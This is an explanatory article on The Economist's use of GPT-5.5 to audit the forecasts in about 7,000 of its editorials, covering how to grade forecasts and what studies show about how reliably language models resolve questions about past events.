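# The Economist's use of GPT-5.5 to grade the forecasts in 7,000 of its own editorials

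## What did The Economist do, and what did it find?

Journalists at The Economist, a weekly newspaper in London, used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 to review about 7,000 of the newspaper's past editorials. In early July 2026 The Economist reported that about half of the forecasts in them had come true, and that those that were not too bold came true more often.

The Economist tested its own forecasts and published the score in an article titled "Is The Economist always wrong?". The newspaper therefore had a stake in the result.

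James Wilson founded The Economist in 1843. It still calls itself a newspaper, though most readers would now call it a magazine. On its history page, The Economist traces this habit to Wilson's prospectus, which promised a weekly paper every Saturday. The New Statesman (2019) put The Economist's print circulation at 859,000 and listed Karl Marx, Woodrow Wilson and John Maynard Keynes among its former subscribers. In a September 2018 editorial for its 175th anniversary, The Economist's editors wrote that it was created "to campaign for liberalism", by which they mean roughly free trade, open markets and individual liberty.

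### Leaders, and why they contain forecasts

British journalists call a newspaper's editorials "leaders", short for "leading articles". At The Economist, leaders are unsigned pieces in which staff writers state the paper's view on a current issue. Nearly all the paper's other articles are unsigned too. The usual explanation, repeated in doc.surf's encyclopedia-style page *the economist*, is that the paper wants to speak with a collective voice.

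Leaders, unlike news articles, take a side. The Washington Post's *The Economics of the Colonial Cringe* (1991), an unfriendly essay on The Economist's American following, said that both The Economist and the Wall Street Journal run news articles that try to convey how complicated events are, and editorial pages that are in a kind of war with them. An audit of leaders therefore tests the paper's judgement, not the accuracy of its reporting. The Economist's journalists made a similar distinction at the start of their article. According to Feedbagel's *The Economist uses AI to audit the accuracy of its own predictions*, a machine-written summary, they credited fact-checking with catching most embarrassing errors about the present but called the future "trickier".

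Because leaders are anonymous, their forecasts also form the institution's record rather than any individual writer's. Three editors ran the paper for long stretches after 2000 (Bill Emmott until 2006, John Micklethwait until 2015, then Zanny Minton Beddoes), and writers came and went under each of them. A single score for the leaders of those years averages over all these people, so it is hard to read as a measure of any one person's skill. It is also an uncertain guide to how far to trust next week's leader, whose writer may have contributed little or nothing to the total.

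Writers of leaders mostly make forecasts to support their advice. The contents list of The Economist's *July 4th 2026* issue opens with what appear, from the paper's usual order, to be its five leaders. Two of their headlines contain the word "should": America should not imprison frontier AI, and Turkey and Israel should trade energy rather than insults. Anyone who argues that two governments should trade energy needs some view of what the trade would bring and what will happen without it. Sometimes the writer states that view as a forecast, but often it is an unstated reason that the reader is expected to supply.

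The Economist's editorial writers also have a reputation for not hedging, which makes their mistakes easier to spot. Brendan Bracken, the paper's managing director for 17 years, wrote in 1952 that many readers treated it as an oracle, as did its editorial writers (quoted in *Empire Loyalists*, Dublin Review of Books). Michael Kinsley, an American journalist who once worked at The Economist, described the standard editorial as the work of someone who began with the certainty that three steps must be taken at once (quoted in *Cringe and whinge*, Crooked Timber, 2007). The audit article opens with an old comparison of the editorials' tone to the "voice of God". These jibes, some of them affectionate, are not evidence about accuracy, but they help explain why the question in the article's title is pointed.

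### GPT-5.5

A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers train the model further on examples and scored attempts so that it continues a request with a useful reply.

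A model that can continue a passage can be used to read editorials. The passage can be an editorial followed by an instruction, such as to list every statement in it about the future, and the continuation is the list. Nobody has to write a rule for what a forecast looks like, which would be hard because English has countless ways to say that something will happen. The model was also trained on text about the events that followed many of the older editorials, so it may be able to judge their forecasts without looking up what happened. That helps it grade forecasts but is also one reason to doubt its grades.

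OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*). Its successor, GPT-5.6, came out in the week of July 6th to 12th, just after the audit appeared (Vidmar, 2026, *Junior Programmers Are Down 19%*). The score comes from GPT-5.5 alone, and a newer model could grade the same editorials somewhat differently.

A model is useful here because there is so much text. If an editorial averages 700 words, 7,000 of them contain 4.9 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 330 hours, or eight working weeks, just to read them. Checking the forecasts against events would take even longer. A newspaper could pay people to do this, but few would do so to measure how often their own forecasts were wrong.

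### From leaders to a score

The Economist took several steps to get from its archive of editorials to the finding that its forecasts' hit rate varies with their boldness, and each step involved a choice that could change the result.

A person or program has to find the forecasts, meaning statements about the future that later events can show to be right or wrong. Many forward-looking sentences in editorials don't meet that test. Econlib, an economics site, criticised an Economist editorial on the Arab spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, for this reason. The editorial's writer was confident that the upheaval would eventually turn out well, and accepted that this might take decades, but didn't say what would count as a good outcome. The critic asked whether the rise of Islamic State a year later showed the editorial to be wrong, and what a decade of its rule in Syria and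 Iraq would show. Neither question can be answered without knowing what the writer meant by a good outcome. A strict grader would find no forecast in such a passage, while a lenient one would find an optimistic forecast and probably mark it wrong.

The next step is resolution, which means deciding, by a stated rule and date, whether a forecast came true. In this audit, GPT-5.5 was the grader, meaning it resolved the forecasts.

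Boldness, which has to be judged separately, is the distance between a forecast and the consensus when it was made, meaning what most informed people expected or market prices implied. A forecast that agrees with everyone is not bold, however firmly the writer puts it, so the editorials' famous tone is no guide. Sometimes the consensus is a number. In *Oil markets are still in La La land*, from April 2026, The Economist disagreed with the prices at which oil was trading, and the gap between those prices and its own view measures how bold the forecast was. Most subjects have no such price, so to rate a 2003 forecast about, say, French pension reform, a grader has to reconstruct what informed people expected at the time. The editorial itself may help, since editorial writers like to describe the view they are about to attack, though their descriptions are not always fair.

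The last stage is a count. The hit rate is the share of resolved forecasts that came true:

hit rate = forecasts that came true ÷ forecasts resolved

This formula does not use the number of leaders (editorials). The 7,000 leaders could contain many more or far fewer than 7,000 forecasts, since one may hold five and another none. As a hypothetical example, if they yielded 10,000 forecasts, of which 2,000 were too vague to mark or not yet due, and 4,000 of the remaining 8,000 came true, the hit rate would be 50%. Dividing the 4,000 successes by all 10,000 forecasts would give 40%, and dividing them by the 7,000 leaders would give 57%, which is not a meaningful figure. A 50% hit rate would therefore not mean that half of the leaders were right.

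Forecasts from the same editorial also tend to succeed or fail together. A writer who misjudges the course of a war may, as a result, also misjudge the price of grain, the next election and the exchange rate. An auditor could defend counting these as four misses or as one mistake, but counting each forecast separately gives more weight to editorials that make many forecasts.

The Economist's article is behind a paywall. The open summaries of it do not report the instructions given to the model, the number of forecasts, the rules for marking truth and boldness, any breakdown of the results by subject or period, or whether people checked a sample of the marks.

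The period covered appears to be roughly 2000 to 2026, based on the label on the article's interactive scatter plot. January 2000 to early July 2026 is about 26 and a half years, so 7,000 leaders would average 264 a year, or a little over five per weekly issue. An issue carries about five, so the total is about what one would expect if the journalists gave the model every leader from the period, or nearly every one. If so, that is a real strength of the design. People who tally a pundit's forecasts from memory tend to recall the spectacular failures, while pundits listing their own forecasts tend to favour the triumphs. Using a complete archive avoids both biases, though the selection of forecasts within each leader can still introduce another.

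The best-known failure that the journalists mention, a warning about very cheap oil, dates from 1999, a year before the chart begins. They may have included it only as an opening anecdote.

### The results

The Economist reported that about half of the forecasts came true, and that the less bold ones did better than the boldest.

The Economist's editors gave the comparison in slightly more detail in a companion leader, "We woz wrong about oil", in the issue of July 4th. The paper had wrongly mocked oil traders that spring for expecting prices to fall, and the editors conceded that "The market bested us" (quoted in Feedbagel's *The Economist admits it was wrong about oil price prediction*, 2026). Of the paper's wider record, they wrote, "When we are moderately out-of-consensus, our record is good" (reproduced in *Prediction*, a post on Grunberg's personal blog). They said that the more outlandish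 predictions were, unsurprisingly, more likely to be wrong, and that they would keep predicting.

The wording is imprecise. "Good" could mean a hit rate of 55% or 75%, and the passage doesn't define where a moderate departure from the consensus ends and an outlandish one begins. The two sentences also omit forecasts that agreed with the consensus. One would expect these to have done best, since events that most informed people expect usually happen more often than those they dismiss. But the published statements would also fit a record in which the paper did best when it departed slightly from the consensus and worse when it agreed. That pattern would be much more to the paper's credit, because it would suggest that its writers knew something others did not.

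The overall figure also isn't enough to work out how large the gap is between the bold forecasts and the rest. It is an average of the groups weighted by size, so if fewer than half of the bold forecasts came true, more than half of the others must have. How many more depends on how many forecasts were bold. If, to use invented numbers again, 30% of the bold forecasts came true and they made up a quarter of the total, the rest must have had a hit rate of about 57% to bring the average to 50%. If they made up only a tenth, the rest would have needed just 52%. A reader would have some reason to treat the ordinary forecasts as better than the headline figure suggests in the first case, but almost none in the second, where the useful lesson would apply only to a small number of bold forecasts.

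Grunberg, a Dutch novelist, was not persuaded that moderate dissent is better than outlandish dissent, and replied that the editors should cherish black swans, rare events that almost nobody sees coming. The hit rate cannot settle that disagreement because it counts every forecast equally. A correct warning of a financial crash adds as much to the score as a correct guess that a finance minister would keep the job.

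## How do you decide whether a forecast came true?

A grader has to decide what a forecast claimed, when it should have come true and what would count as success. The Economist's editors have publicly regretted two forecasts about the price of oil, made 27 years apart, and the verdict on each depends on those decisions.

### Five-dollar oil

In early March 1999 oil cost about $10 a barrel, half its price two years earlier, and The Economist ran a cover story called "Drowning in oil". The archive of a mailing list run by the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq has both the editorial of that title and the longer accompanying article. The famous line comes from the article, whose writer suggested that $10 "might actually be too optimistic" and continued, "We may be heading for $5."

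Oil went up instead, and its price had more than doubled before the end of the year. Bill Emmott, the editor at the time, later told the Financial Times that this was one of his most embarrassing covers. In the interview, quoted in skirchner's blog post *True Confessions of Bill Emmott* (2006), he traced the idea to a lunch with an oil executive at which everybody started wondering what would happen if the price fell to $5. EU Referendum's blog post *What do they know?* (2008) puts the average price at $16.56 for 1999 and $27.39 for 2000, and notes that oil never came near $5.

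That line isn't in the leader, so an auditor of leaders would never see it, though it looks like an easy miss to mark. The episode probably also predates the audited years. The leader mentions $5 only conditionally. Its writer argued that if the Gulf states, short of cash, decided to raise their revenues by pumping more oil, they could push the price "from today's $10 to as little as $5". They did not do so, and OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, agreed to cut output later that month. Conditional bets are usually called off when the condition fails, and by that rule the leader's $5 was neither right nor wrong.

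The real mistakes are in plainer sentences. The leader's writer thought the world was awash with oil and "likely to remain so". The article's writer saw little chance of a rebound, and expected any cuts OPEC agreed at its March 23rd meeting to have only a small effect. That last forecast is much easier to grade than the line about $5, because it names an event and a date and has no "may" in it. It also looks wrong, since prices climbed after the cartel cut output.

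A generous grader could even give the leader a pass. The writer mostly warned that cheap oil would drive expensive producers out of business and leave the world dependent on a few unstable Gulf governments, and urged consuming countries to raise petrol taxes and look for alternatives to the petrol engine while they could. The writer closed by calling it "unwise to assume" that cheap oil would last for ever. It didn't last, though the cause was not the toppled monarchy the writer had in mind. One leader can therefore contain a correct forecast, a wrong one and a conditional one whose condition was never met, so its mark depends on which sentence the grader picks.

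The $5 warning was not very bold either, if boldness means departing from the consensus. The trade magazine World Oil (2000) reported that by the end of February 1999 many people believed Saudi Arabia had decided to raise output, drive the price down to $5 and perhaps hold it there for five years or more. Oil & Gas Journal's *Outlook for oil in new century remains solid despite bouts of volatility* (2001) described the cover's title as the worldwide consensus at the time. The Economist's best-known failure therefore seems to have come from agreeing with the consensus. One case does not overturn the audit's finding that the boldest forecasts did worse on average, but it is a reason to check how the grader measured boldness.

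### The traders in la-la land

America and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026. The war closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf, and cut off about 14m barrels of oil a day.

Tofel, who writes a newsletter about journalism, traced the warnings of $150 oil in *Oil Prices and Lessons for the Press from a Failure of Expertise*. Qatar's energy minister gave the first prominent one, a week into the war. On March 12th the Wall Street Journal reported that Goldman Sachs thought oil could reach $150 if the strait was still closed on April 1st. Two weeks later JP Morgan predicted the same price if it was still closed on May 1st, and UBS published a similar prediction.

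"Oil markets are still in La La land", a leader published at the end of April, took the analysts' side against the traders. Futures contracts fix a price today for oil delivered later, so their prices roughly show what traders expect. According to The Economist, futures prices implied that oil would get cheaper every month for the rest of the year, "ending 2026 at about $88". The newspaper thought this far too optimistic, and added that spot prices (for oil available now) "may" have further to climb.

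In early July the editors conceded that their prediction had failed. "Our prediction went about as well as the war," they wrote, in a passage that Feedbagel quotes. Brent crude, the North Sea oil whose price is the world's main benchmark, had dropped to just over $70.

Oil then rose again. Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 13.63% This Month* (2026) and *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 2.07% to Settle at $96.57* (2026) give Dow Jones's settlement prices, the official prices at the end of each trading day. The latest price comes from a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Oil falls after US employment declines, crude inventories build* (2026). For some dates in between there are only rounder figures, from an Economist article that Climateer Invest reposted as *How the world has avoided an oil catastrophe so far* (2026), the headline of Econbrowser's *Brent above $100*, and RiEnergia's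 *What 2026 taught us about oil prices* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Brent, $ a barrel | Compared with $88 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31st (highest settlement of the year) | 118.35 | 30 above | Morningstar |
| April 17th | under 90 | at most 2 above | The Economist |
| April 30th (spike during the day) | over 125 | more than 37 above | The Economist |
| May 12th | 106 | 18 above | Climateer Invest |
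| June 30th (worked out from October's figures) | 72.92 | 15 below | Morningstar |
| Early July, when the editors conceded | just over 70 | nearly 18 below | Feedbagel |
| Later in July | over 100 | more than 12 above | Econbrowser |
| Late August | about 88 | level | RiEnergia |
| October 30th | 117.64 | 30 above | Morningstar |
| November 26th | 96.57 | 9 above | Morningstar |
| December 4th | 91.63 | 4 above | AsiaOne |

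Suppose the editorial was predicting that Brent would end the year above the traders' $88. The deadline is then December 31st, and the editors marked the forecast wrong almost six months early. Three weeks later Brent was above $88. It was at about $88 in late August and well above it at the end of October. On December 4th, with nearly four weeks to go, Brent was $3.63 above $88, so the forecast that The Economist apologised for may yet come true.

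The editors do have a defence, which rests on a change of wording. In July they wrote that the traders had expected oil to fall to $88 "by the end of the year". That can mean at any point before the year ends, in which case the traders had already been proved right by the end of June, whatever happened later. But the April leader has futures prices *ending* the year at about $88, which refers to late December. A grader should hold forecasters to the words they used at the time. Otherwise they can restate their claims once they know the outcome, and most will be less self-critical than The Economist's editors were.

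A grader might instead read the editorial as a forecast of direction, that oil prices would keep rising from their level at the end of April. That forecast did badly. Brent had already closed at $118.35 in March, and through the autumn it never closed higher. The path traders expected was also wrong. Futures prices had implied a fall in every remaining month of the year, but Brent rose every month from July to October.

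On the most sympathetic reading, the leader's real claim was that traders were overconfident. Its writer listed three things they had to believe: that America and Iran would soon reach a deal, that the deal would reopen the strait, and that petrol and jet fuel would be plentiful soon afterwards. The two governments did agree a memorandum on a ceasefire in mid-June, which counted in the traders' favour. But by late July it had broken down and traffic through the strait had effectively halted, according to Haigh (2026) in *Trump's ability to talk down oil prices is being tested*. In November loadings of crude and fuel in the Gulf were back above 80% of their pre-war level, according to AsiaOne, though Iran was still attacking tankers. The writer's doubts look much better founded now than they did in the week of the apology.

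That is hard to turn into a grade, however, because a futures price is a single number and does not show how sure traders were of it. Traders who priced year-end oil at $88 may have thought anything from $60 to $130 was quite possible, in which case the swings of the summer and autumn would not have surprised them. To show that they were overconfident, a grader would need either many similar cases or the prices of options, which depend on how widely traders expect the oil price to move.

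The year-end price seems the fairest of these readings, because it is the only one for which the editorial gives both a number and a date. A careful grader working in early July would have marked the forecast as not yet due.

Whether the forecast was bold is no easier to settle. The leader was well out of line with the futures market but conventional compared with Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan and UBS, and its writer cited energy experts who thought Brent should be well over $150. A grader who takes market prices as the consensus will call the forecast bold, while one who relies on what the experts were telling newspapers will call it safe.

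### Deadlines and thresholds

Most forecasts in leaders come without a date, so the grader has to supply one. In the 1999 leader, for example, the writer boasted that The Economist had forecast an oil glut in 1973, when most people feared that nothing could stop OPEC from raising prices as it pleased. A glut did come, but only after a second oil shock, which followed the Iranian revolution, and a peak in the price in 1980. The forecast therefore fails with a five-year deadline but succeeds with a 15-year one. Long deadlines favour predictions that something will happen eventually over predictions that it never will.

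Revised forecasts raise a similar problem. After prices fell, the Dutch bank ABN AMRO published new forecasts in *Oil's bearish turn premature, but worst looks behind us* (2026), including $80 for Brent at the end of 2026. On December 4th the $80 forecast was further from the actual price than the traders' $88 from April. A grader who counts only a forecaster's latest view will get a different score from one who counts every view on the date it was due. The second rule is better for a newspaper, because readers act on each leader when it appears.

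The grader must also say which price counts. On April 30th Brent spiked above $125 but, judging by Dow Jones's figures, settled no higher than $117.64. A forecast that oil would pass $120 that spring would be right by the day's peak but wrong by the closing price. On December 4th Brent was at $91.63 and West Texas Intermediate, the main American benchmark, was at $83.15, so whether "oil" was above $88 depended on the benchmark. The grader must also decide how wide a range "about" allows. If "about $88" allows $5 either way, then by Brent's price on December 4th the traders were right, and so was the paper, which had forecast a higher price.

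Details like these matter only when the outcome is close to what was forecast. The banks' $150 forecasts fail on every one of these measures. Tofel declared them wrong when oil had fallen almost to its pre-war price, and they were still wrong after the autumn rally, because even a rise of $45 from the end of June left Brent more than $30 short. Near misses are therefore the main worry when a grader reads thousands of old leaders. A useful check would be to count how many verdicts change when the deadline moves by a year or the threshold by a tenth.

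### "May" and "could"

Read literally, "We may be heading for $5" cannot be wrong. The same is true of a line that skirchner picked out from "The disappearing dollar", a leader of December 2004, which said the dollar "could tumble further and further". The end of that year proved to be a low point for the currency. The writer had only mentioned a possibility, but probably few readers took it that way.

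Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, discovered how differently people read such phrases. In 1951 he and his colleagues wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. After a State Department official told him he had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely, Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant. Their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. He told the story in a 1964 essay, "Words of Estimative Probability", and proposed fixed ranges for some common terms. "Probable", for example, would mean about 75%. His chart labelled everything between certainty and impossibility "the general area of possibility", and a bare "may" could mean anything in that range.

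A grader can treat a hedged forecast in three ways, none quite satisfactory. Leaving it out is the most literal, but this discards much of what leader writers say about the future and rewards them for hedging whenever they feel unsure. Treating "may" as "will" is unfair to the writer. If "may" means a 30% chance and a writer uses it 100 times with the odds exactly right, about 70 of the events won't happen, and the grader will report a hit rate of 30%. The grader could also assign a probability to each hedging word and compare it with how often the events happened. That is the best method in principle, but it is hard to know what probability a word stands for. Kent's colleagues could not agree on what their own phrase meant shortly after approving it.

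The worst option is to have no rule for words like "could". A grader who counts "could" as a forecast only when the event happens will raise the hit rate without noticing, while one who enjoys catching pundits out will lower it.

### Conditional forecasts

The banks' forecasts of $150 oil were conditional, like the 1999 leader's forecast of $5 oil. The banks' conditions were met, so their forecasts applied, but oil did not reach $150. The strait was still closed on April 1st and May 1st, and The Economist's journalists described it as closed on May 12th, when Brent was at $106.

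Even here the dates are easy to misread. Tofel wrote of predictions that oil would reach $150 "by April 1", and thought their failure should have made journalists more sceptical of the same figure for May 1st. But in his own summary, April 1st is the date for checking whether the strait is open. Goldman's analysts seem to have meant that if it was still closed then, prices could later reach $150. Strict grading would require knowing how much later. The answer doesn't affect the grade here, because oil still hadn't reached $150 by early December, but it would if oil had got there in, say, June.

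Conditions matter a great deal for editorials because so much of their advice takes the form "if the government does this, that will follow". Governments usually do something else, so the promised benefits go untested, while the warnings about what will happen if the advice is ignored can be checked. A hit rate for editorials therefore probably measures the warnings much better than the advice, and it would be a mistake to read it as a score for the policies The Economist recommends.

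A grader might first ask whether a statement was a sincere forecast at all. In *Debunking the Latest Oil Price Myths*, the economist Brooks (2026) argued that talk of $150 or $200 oil was really lobbying by an industry that dislikes any interference with its markets. He may be partly right. But a grader can't see motives, and editorials are a form of advocacy too, so excluding forecasts on these grounds would leave few to grade. It seems better to grade what a forecast said, regardless of why it was made.

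### Partial credit

Marking a forecast only right or wrong ignores how close it came. Goldman's analysts were wrong about $150, but Brent closed above $118, almost twice its lowest price of the year, $59.96 on January 7th. A prediction in March that the war would hardly affect oil would have been much worse, but would also score zero.

Where a forecast contains a number, the grader can instead measure how far off it was. By December 4th the traders' $88 was off by less than $4. Most forecasts in editorials contain no number, and for those a grader might give half a mark if the direction was right but the size was wrong. The treatment of partial successes can change the overall result considerably. In a set of 100 forecasts where 40 clearly came true, 40 clearly failed and 20 were partly right, the hit rate is 40% if the partial successes count as failures, 50% if they earn half a mark and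 60% if they count as hits. Rather different records could therefore all produce a result of "about half" if they were graded under different rules.

Splitting a forecast into parts is often better than giving it half a mark. Each of the three beliefs that the April leader attributed to traders can have its own date and test. For the first, the grader would ask whether the two governments had signed anything by the end of June, and for the second, how many tankers a day were passing through the strait a month after that. Readers would learn more about where the writer's judgement was good from these answers than from a single mark. However, splitting forecasts gives extra weight to long, detailed ones.

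### Claims too vague to grade

Some passages are too vague to grade, such as a leader on the Arab spring whose writer never said what a good outcome would be. Bryan Caplan, an American economist, made that complaint on Econlib in June 2014. He suggested giving The Economist's proofs and a red pen to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' political forecasts, so that he could strike out the "elastic punditry". Caplan conceded that almost nobody would want to buy the result.

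Caplan's complaint is fair, and the replies to his post unintentionally strengthen it. One reader answered his question about Islamic State by saying that the group had existed in Iraq under other names since 2003, long before the uprisings, and so could not be a consequence of them. Two informed people therefore disagreed about whether a disaster that had already happened counted against the forecast, and no human or machine grader could have settled the question from the text of the editorial.

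The leader's writer came closer to a testable claim at the start, admitting that no country in the region was yet plainly on course to become a stable, peaceful democracy. A grader could turn that into a forecast that, say, by the end of 2023 at least one of Tunisia, Libya, Yemen and Egypt would have held two free national elections in a row and handed over power peacefully after one of them. But the grader would then be marking their own forecast, and a stricter or looser version might get the opposite mark.

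Leaving such passages out is more honest, but the hit rate then describes only the forecasts that were clear enough to fail. If leader writers are precise when they feel confident and vague when they don't, the forecasts that remain will be better than average, and the score will overstate The Economist's accuracy. The score could also understate it, because writers may reserve numbers and dates for their most dramatic claims. Any hit rate should appear alongside the share of forecasts that the grader set aside as too vague, which would help readers judge this possible bias.

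## Can a language model grade old forecasts reliably?

In recent tests, language models gave the right verdict on clearly worded questions about past events roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Editorials are harder to grade. Even a grader that is right 86% of the time can produce a hit rate of 50% when the true rate is 40% or 60%.

### Four steps, and what goes wrong at each

To grade the forecasts in an old text, a model generally has to extract them, turn them into checkable questions, gather evidence of what happened and judge each forecast. GPT-5.5 may have followed different steps for The Economist, and it is not clear whether it could search the web.

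Suppose an editorial in 2010 said, "Optimists say austerity will soon restore growth, but Greece will never repay its debts in full." A model extracting forecasts could miss the second half, or it could drop "optimists say" and attribute to the newspaper a view that the writer was disputing. Editorials often present an opposing view before arguing against it, so the second mistake could be common. The accuracy figures below don't measure extraction errors, because each test gave the grader a finished question.

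The claim about Greece then needs a test and a deadline, and as with the oil forecasts, the choice can decide the verdict. With a deadline of the end of 2012, the forecast counts as right if the test is whether private holders of Greek government bonds took losses, which they did that March. It counts as wrong if the test is whether Greece missed a payment to the IMF, which didn't happen until 2015.

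Even people with money at stake write questions that turn out to be ambiguous. On Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, traders staked over $200m on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders argued about whether that was a suit. The final ruling was no. Wen, Zhou and Huang describe the case in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026). They also showed four models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket questions, half of which had led to disputes, and asked the models to identify the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers think disputes mostly come from how events unfold, not from the wording. Whatever the cause, an auditor can't rely on a model to identify in advance which questions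 will be disputed.

Incomplete search results cause more mistakes than one might expect. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three language models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, giving all three the same search results, up to ten pages per question. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of "Saturday Night Live" that season. He did, but none of the ten pages mentioned it, so all three models answered no. Another was whether the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but the search had returned only old forecasts, and the models treated the lack of any report as evidence that it hadn't.

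A model can also have the evidence and still give the wrong verdict. One Kalshi question was whether America's budget bill would cut Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, by at least $800bn. The search results implied cuts of about $825bn. All three models identified the right figures but answered no, because the search results contained no explicit statement that the bill had become law. Another question was whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album, and one model mistook "Star" for a performer's name.

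In all four examples, the right answer was yes and the models answered no. Kota chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how common the pattern is. If it is common, its effect on an editorial's score depends on what the writer forecast. A model that takes a lack of evidence as proof that nothing happened will mark "the government will fall" wrong and "the government will survive" right.

### How often the verdicts are right

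The best results come from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had models write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered separately, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose the answer when they disagreed. An expert forecaster resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and found four mistakes. From this the researchers estimated an error rate of about 5%, plausibly between 2% and 10%.

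Two of the four mistakes were on questions that had no valid answer because the data they relied on was not available. The expert found three such questions in the sample, and the models had caught only one. On their own, the copies of Gemini would have given a verdict on all 1,499 questions. This weakness is worrying for grading editorials, because a grader should set aside many passages as too vague. The questions were also unusually clear, because the researchers' filters threw out almost nine in ten of the 14,073 drafts, including any that one model did not rate as very certain to be resolvable by another.

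Kota's results were worse. Each of the three models was right on 81% or 82% of the questions, while always answering no would have scored 59%. Accuracy varied widely by subject. When the models voted, they were right on 93% of questions about sport and 91% of those about elections, but only 79% on politics, 67% on economics and 58% on companies. The last two figures are rough, because they come from just 21 and 50 questions. The weaker results still matter here, because The Economist's editorials cover politics, economies and companies much more than sport.

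Much of the difference between 95% and 82% probably comes from how the models searched. Kota gave the models the results of a single query, while the models in the FutureSearch study could keep searching. The filtering must have helped too. GPT-5.5 is newer than the models in both studies and probably makes fewer mistakes. For forecasts that name an event and a date, an accuracy of 90% or more seems quite possible, provided GPT-5.5 could search. Its accuracy on the other forecasts is hard to estimate, because people would also disagree about the right answer.

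Two studies of Polymarket questions offer a rough comparison between language models and people. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers at Chainlink Labs had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, resolve 1,660 questions. It got 89.3% right overall and 99.7% right on sport, while the answers that people submit to Polymarket's resolution system are right 98.2% of the time. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed questions, and the models matched the final ruling between 71% and 90% of the time. Matching the ruling isn't quite the same as being right, because holders of a digital token decide these disputes by vote and some of their rulings, like the one on Zelensky's suit, are contested.

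Wen and colleagues also asked each model every question three times. Alibaba's Qwen Max gave the same answer every time on 96% of the questions, but GPT-4o did so on only 64%. Repeating a question is therefore an easy way to identify unreliable verdicts, though a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

Other studies of models as judges of written work suggest two further problems. One is that irrelevant details can change a verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), models chose the better of two answers, and one of the strongest judges, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. A small model changed 32%. The other problem is that models tend to approve what they are checking. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models checked feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. They accepted over 96% of the valid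 feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Grading a forecast is a different task, and a model with good evidence may be much less inclined to approve. But a single accuracy figure can hide a large imbalance between wrong approvals and wrong rejections.

### What GPT-5.5 can recall, and what search would change

Without search, a model has to rely on what it absorbed in training. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this knowledge with a benchmark called *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and engineering. The models can't look anything up and are told to answer only if they are confident.

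GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest score of any model at the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). But its "hallucination rate" was 86%, compared with 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

It would be easy to read the second figure as meaning that 86% of GPT-5.5's answers were false. It is actually a share of the questions that the model did not get right:

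hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals to answer)

GPT-5.5 answered 57 of every 100 questions correctly and about 37 wrongly. It declined or gave a partly right answer on only about six. The hallucination rate measures how often the model answers wrongly, rather than doing either of these, when it lacks the correct answer.

The 57% is probably too pessimistic for grading editorials. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Whether Britain left the European Union is a much easier question. But editorials also contain plenty of forecasts about subjects like a provincial election in India or a rule on bank capital, and these may be closer to the benchmark in difficulty.

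The 86% is more troubling because a grader needs to be able to answer "can't tell", and GPT-5.5 seldom did so on the benchmark even though the instructions encouraged it. An auditor who relied on the model's memory would get a confident verdict on almost every forecast, with no sign of which were guesses.

Search would help a lot with this, because the model could look up the election result instead of recalling it. Most of its mistakes would then be the kinds Kota describes, where the right page is missing or the model misreads it. Bosse and colleagues also noticed that Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept the snippets on a page of search results without checking their sources. Even with search, a model that rarely declines to answer will probably produce a verdict on a minor forecast from 2003 when no page covers the outcome.

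### Hindsight leakage

A grader has to know what happened to judge whether a forecast was right. But this knowledge can also bias its judgement of what people said or expected beforehand, a problem called hindsight leakage. For instance, when the model decides what the writer was claiming, it may count a "could" as a forecast only if the event happened. Hindsight leakage can also distort ratings of how bold a forecast was.

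The obvious remedy is to tell the model to read the editorial as if it were still the week of publication. Researchers have tested whether models can follow such an instruction, though in forecasting rather than grading. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and told them to use only what was known before January 1st 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the outcomes. The others happened later. Human forecasters had done about equally well on both groups at the time, but the models did much better on the earlier events. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap.

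The researchers also checked that the later questions weren't simply harder. They compared two models on the same questions about the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to January 2025, did much better than GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024. On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

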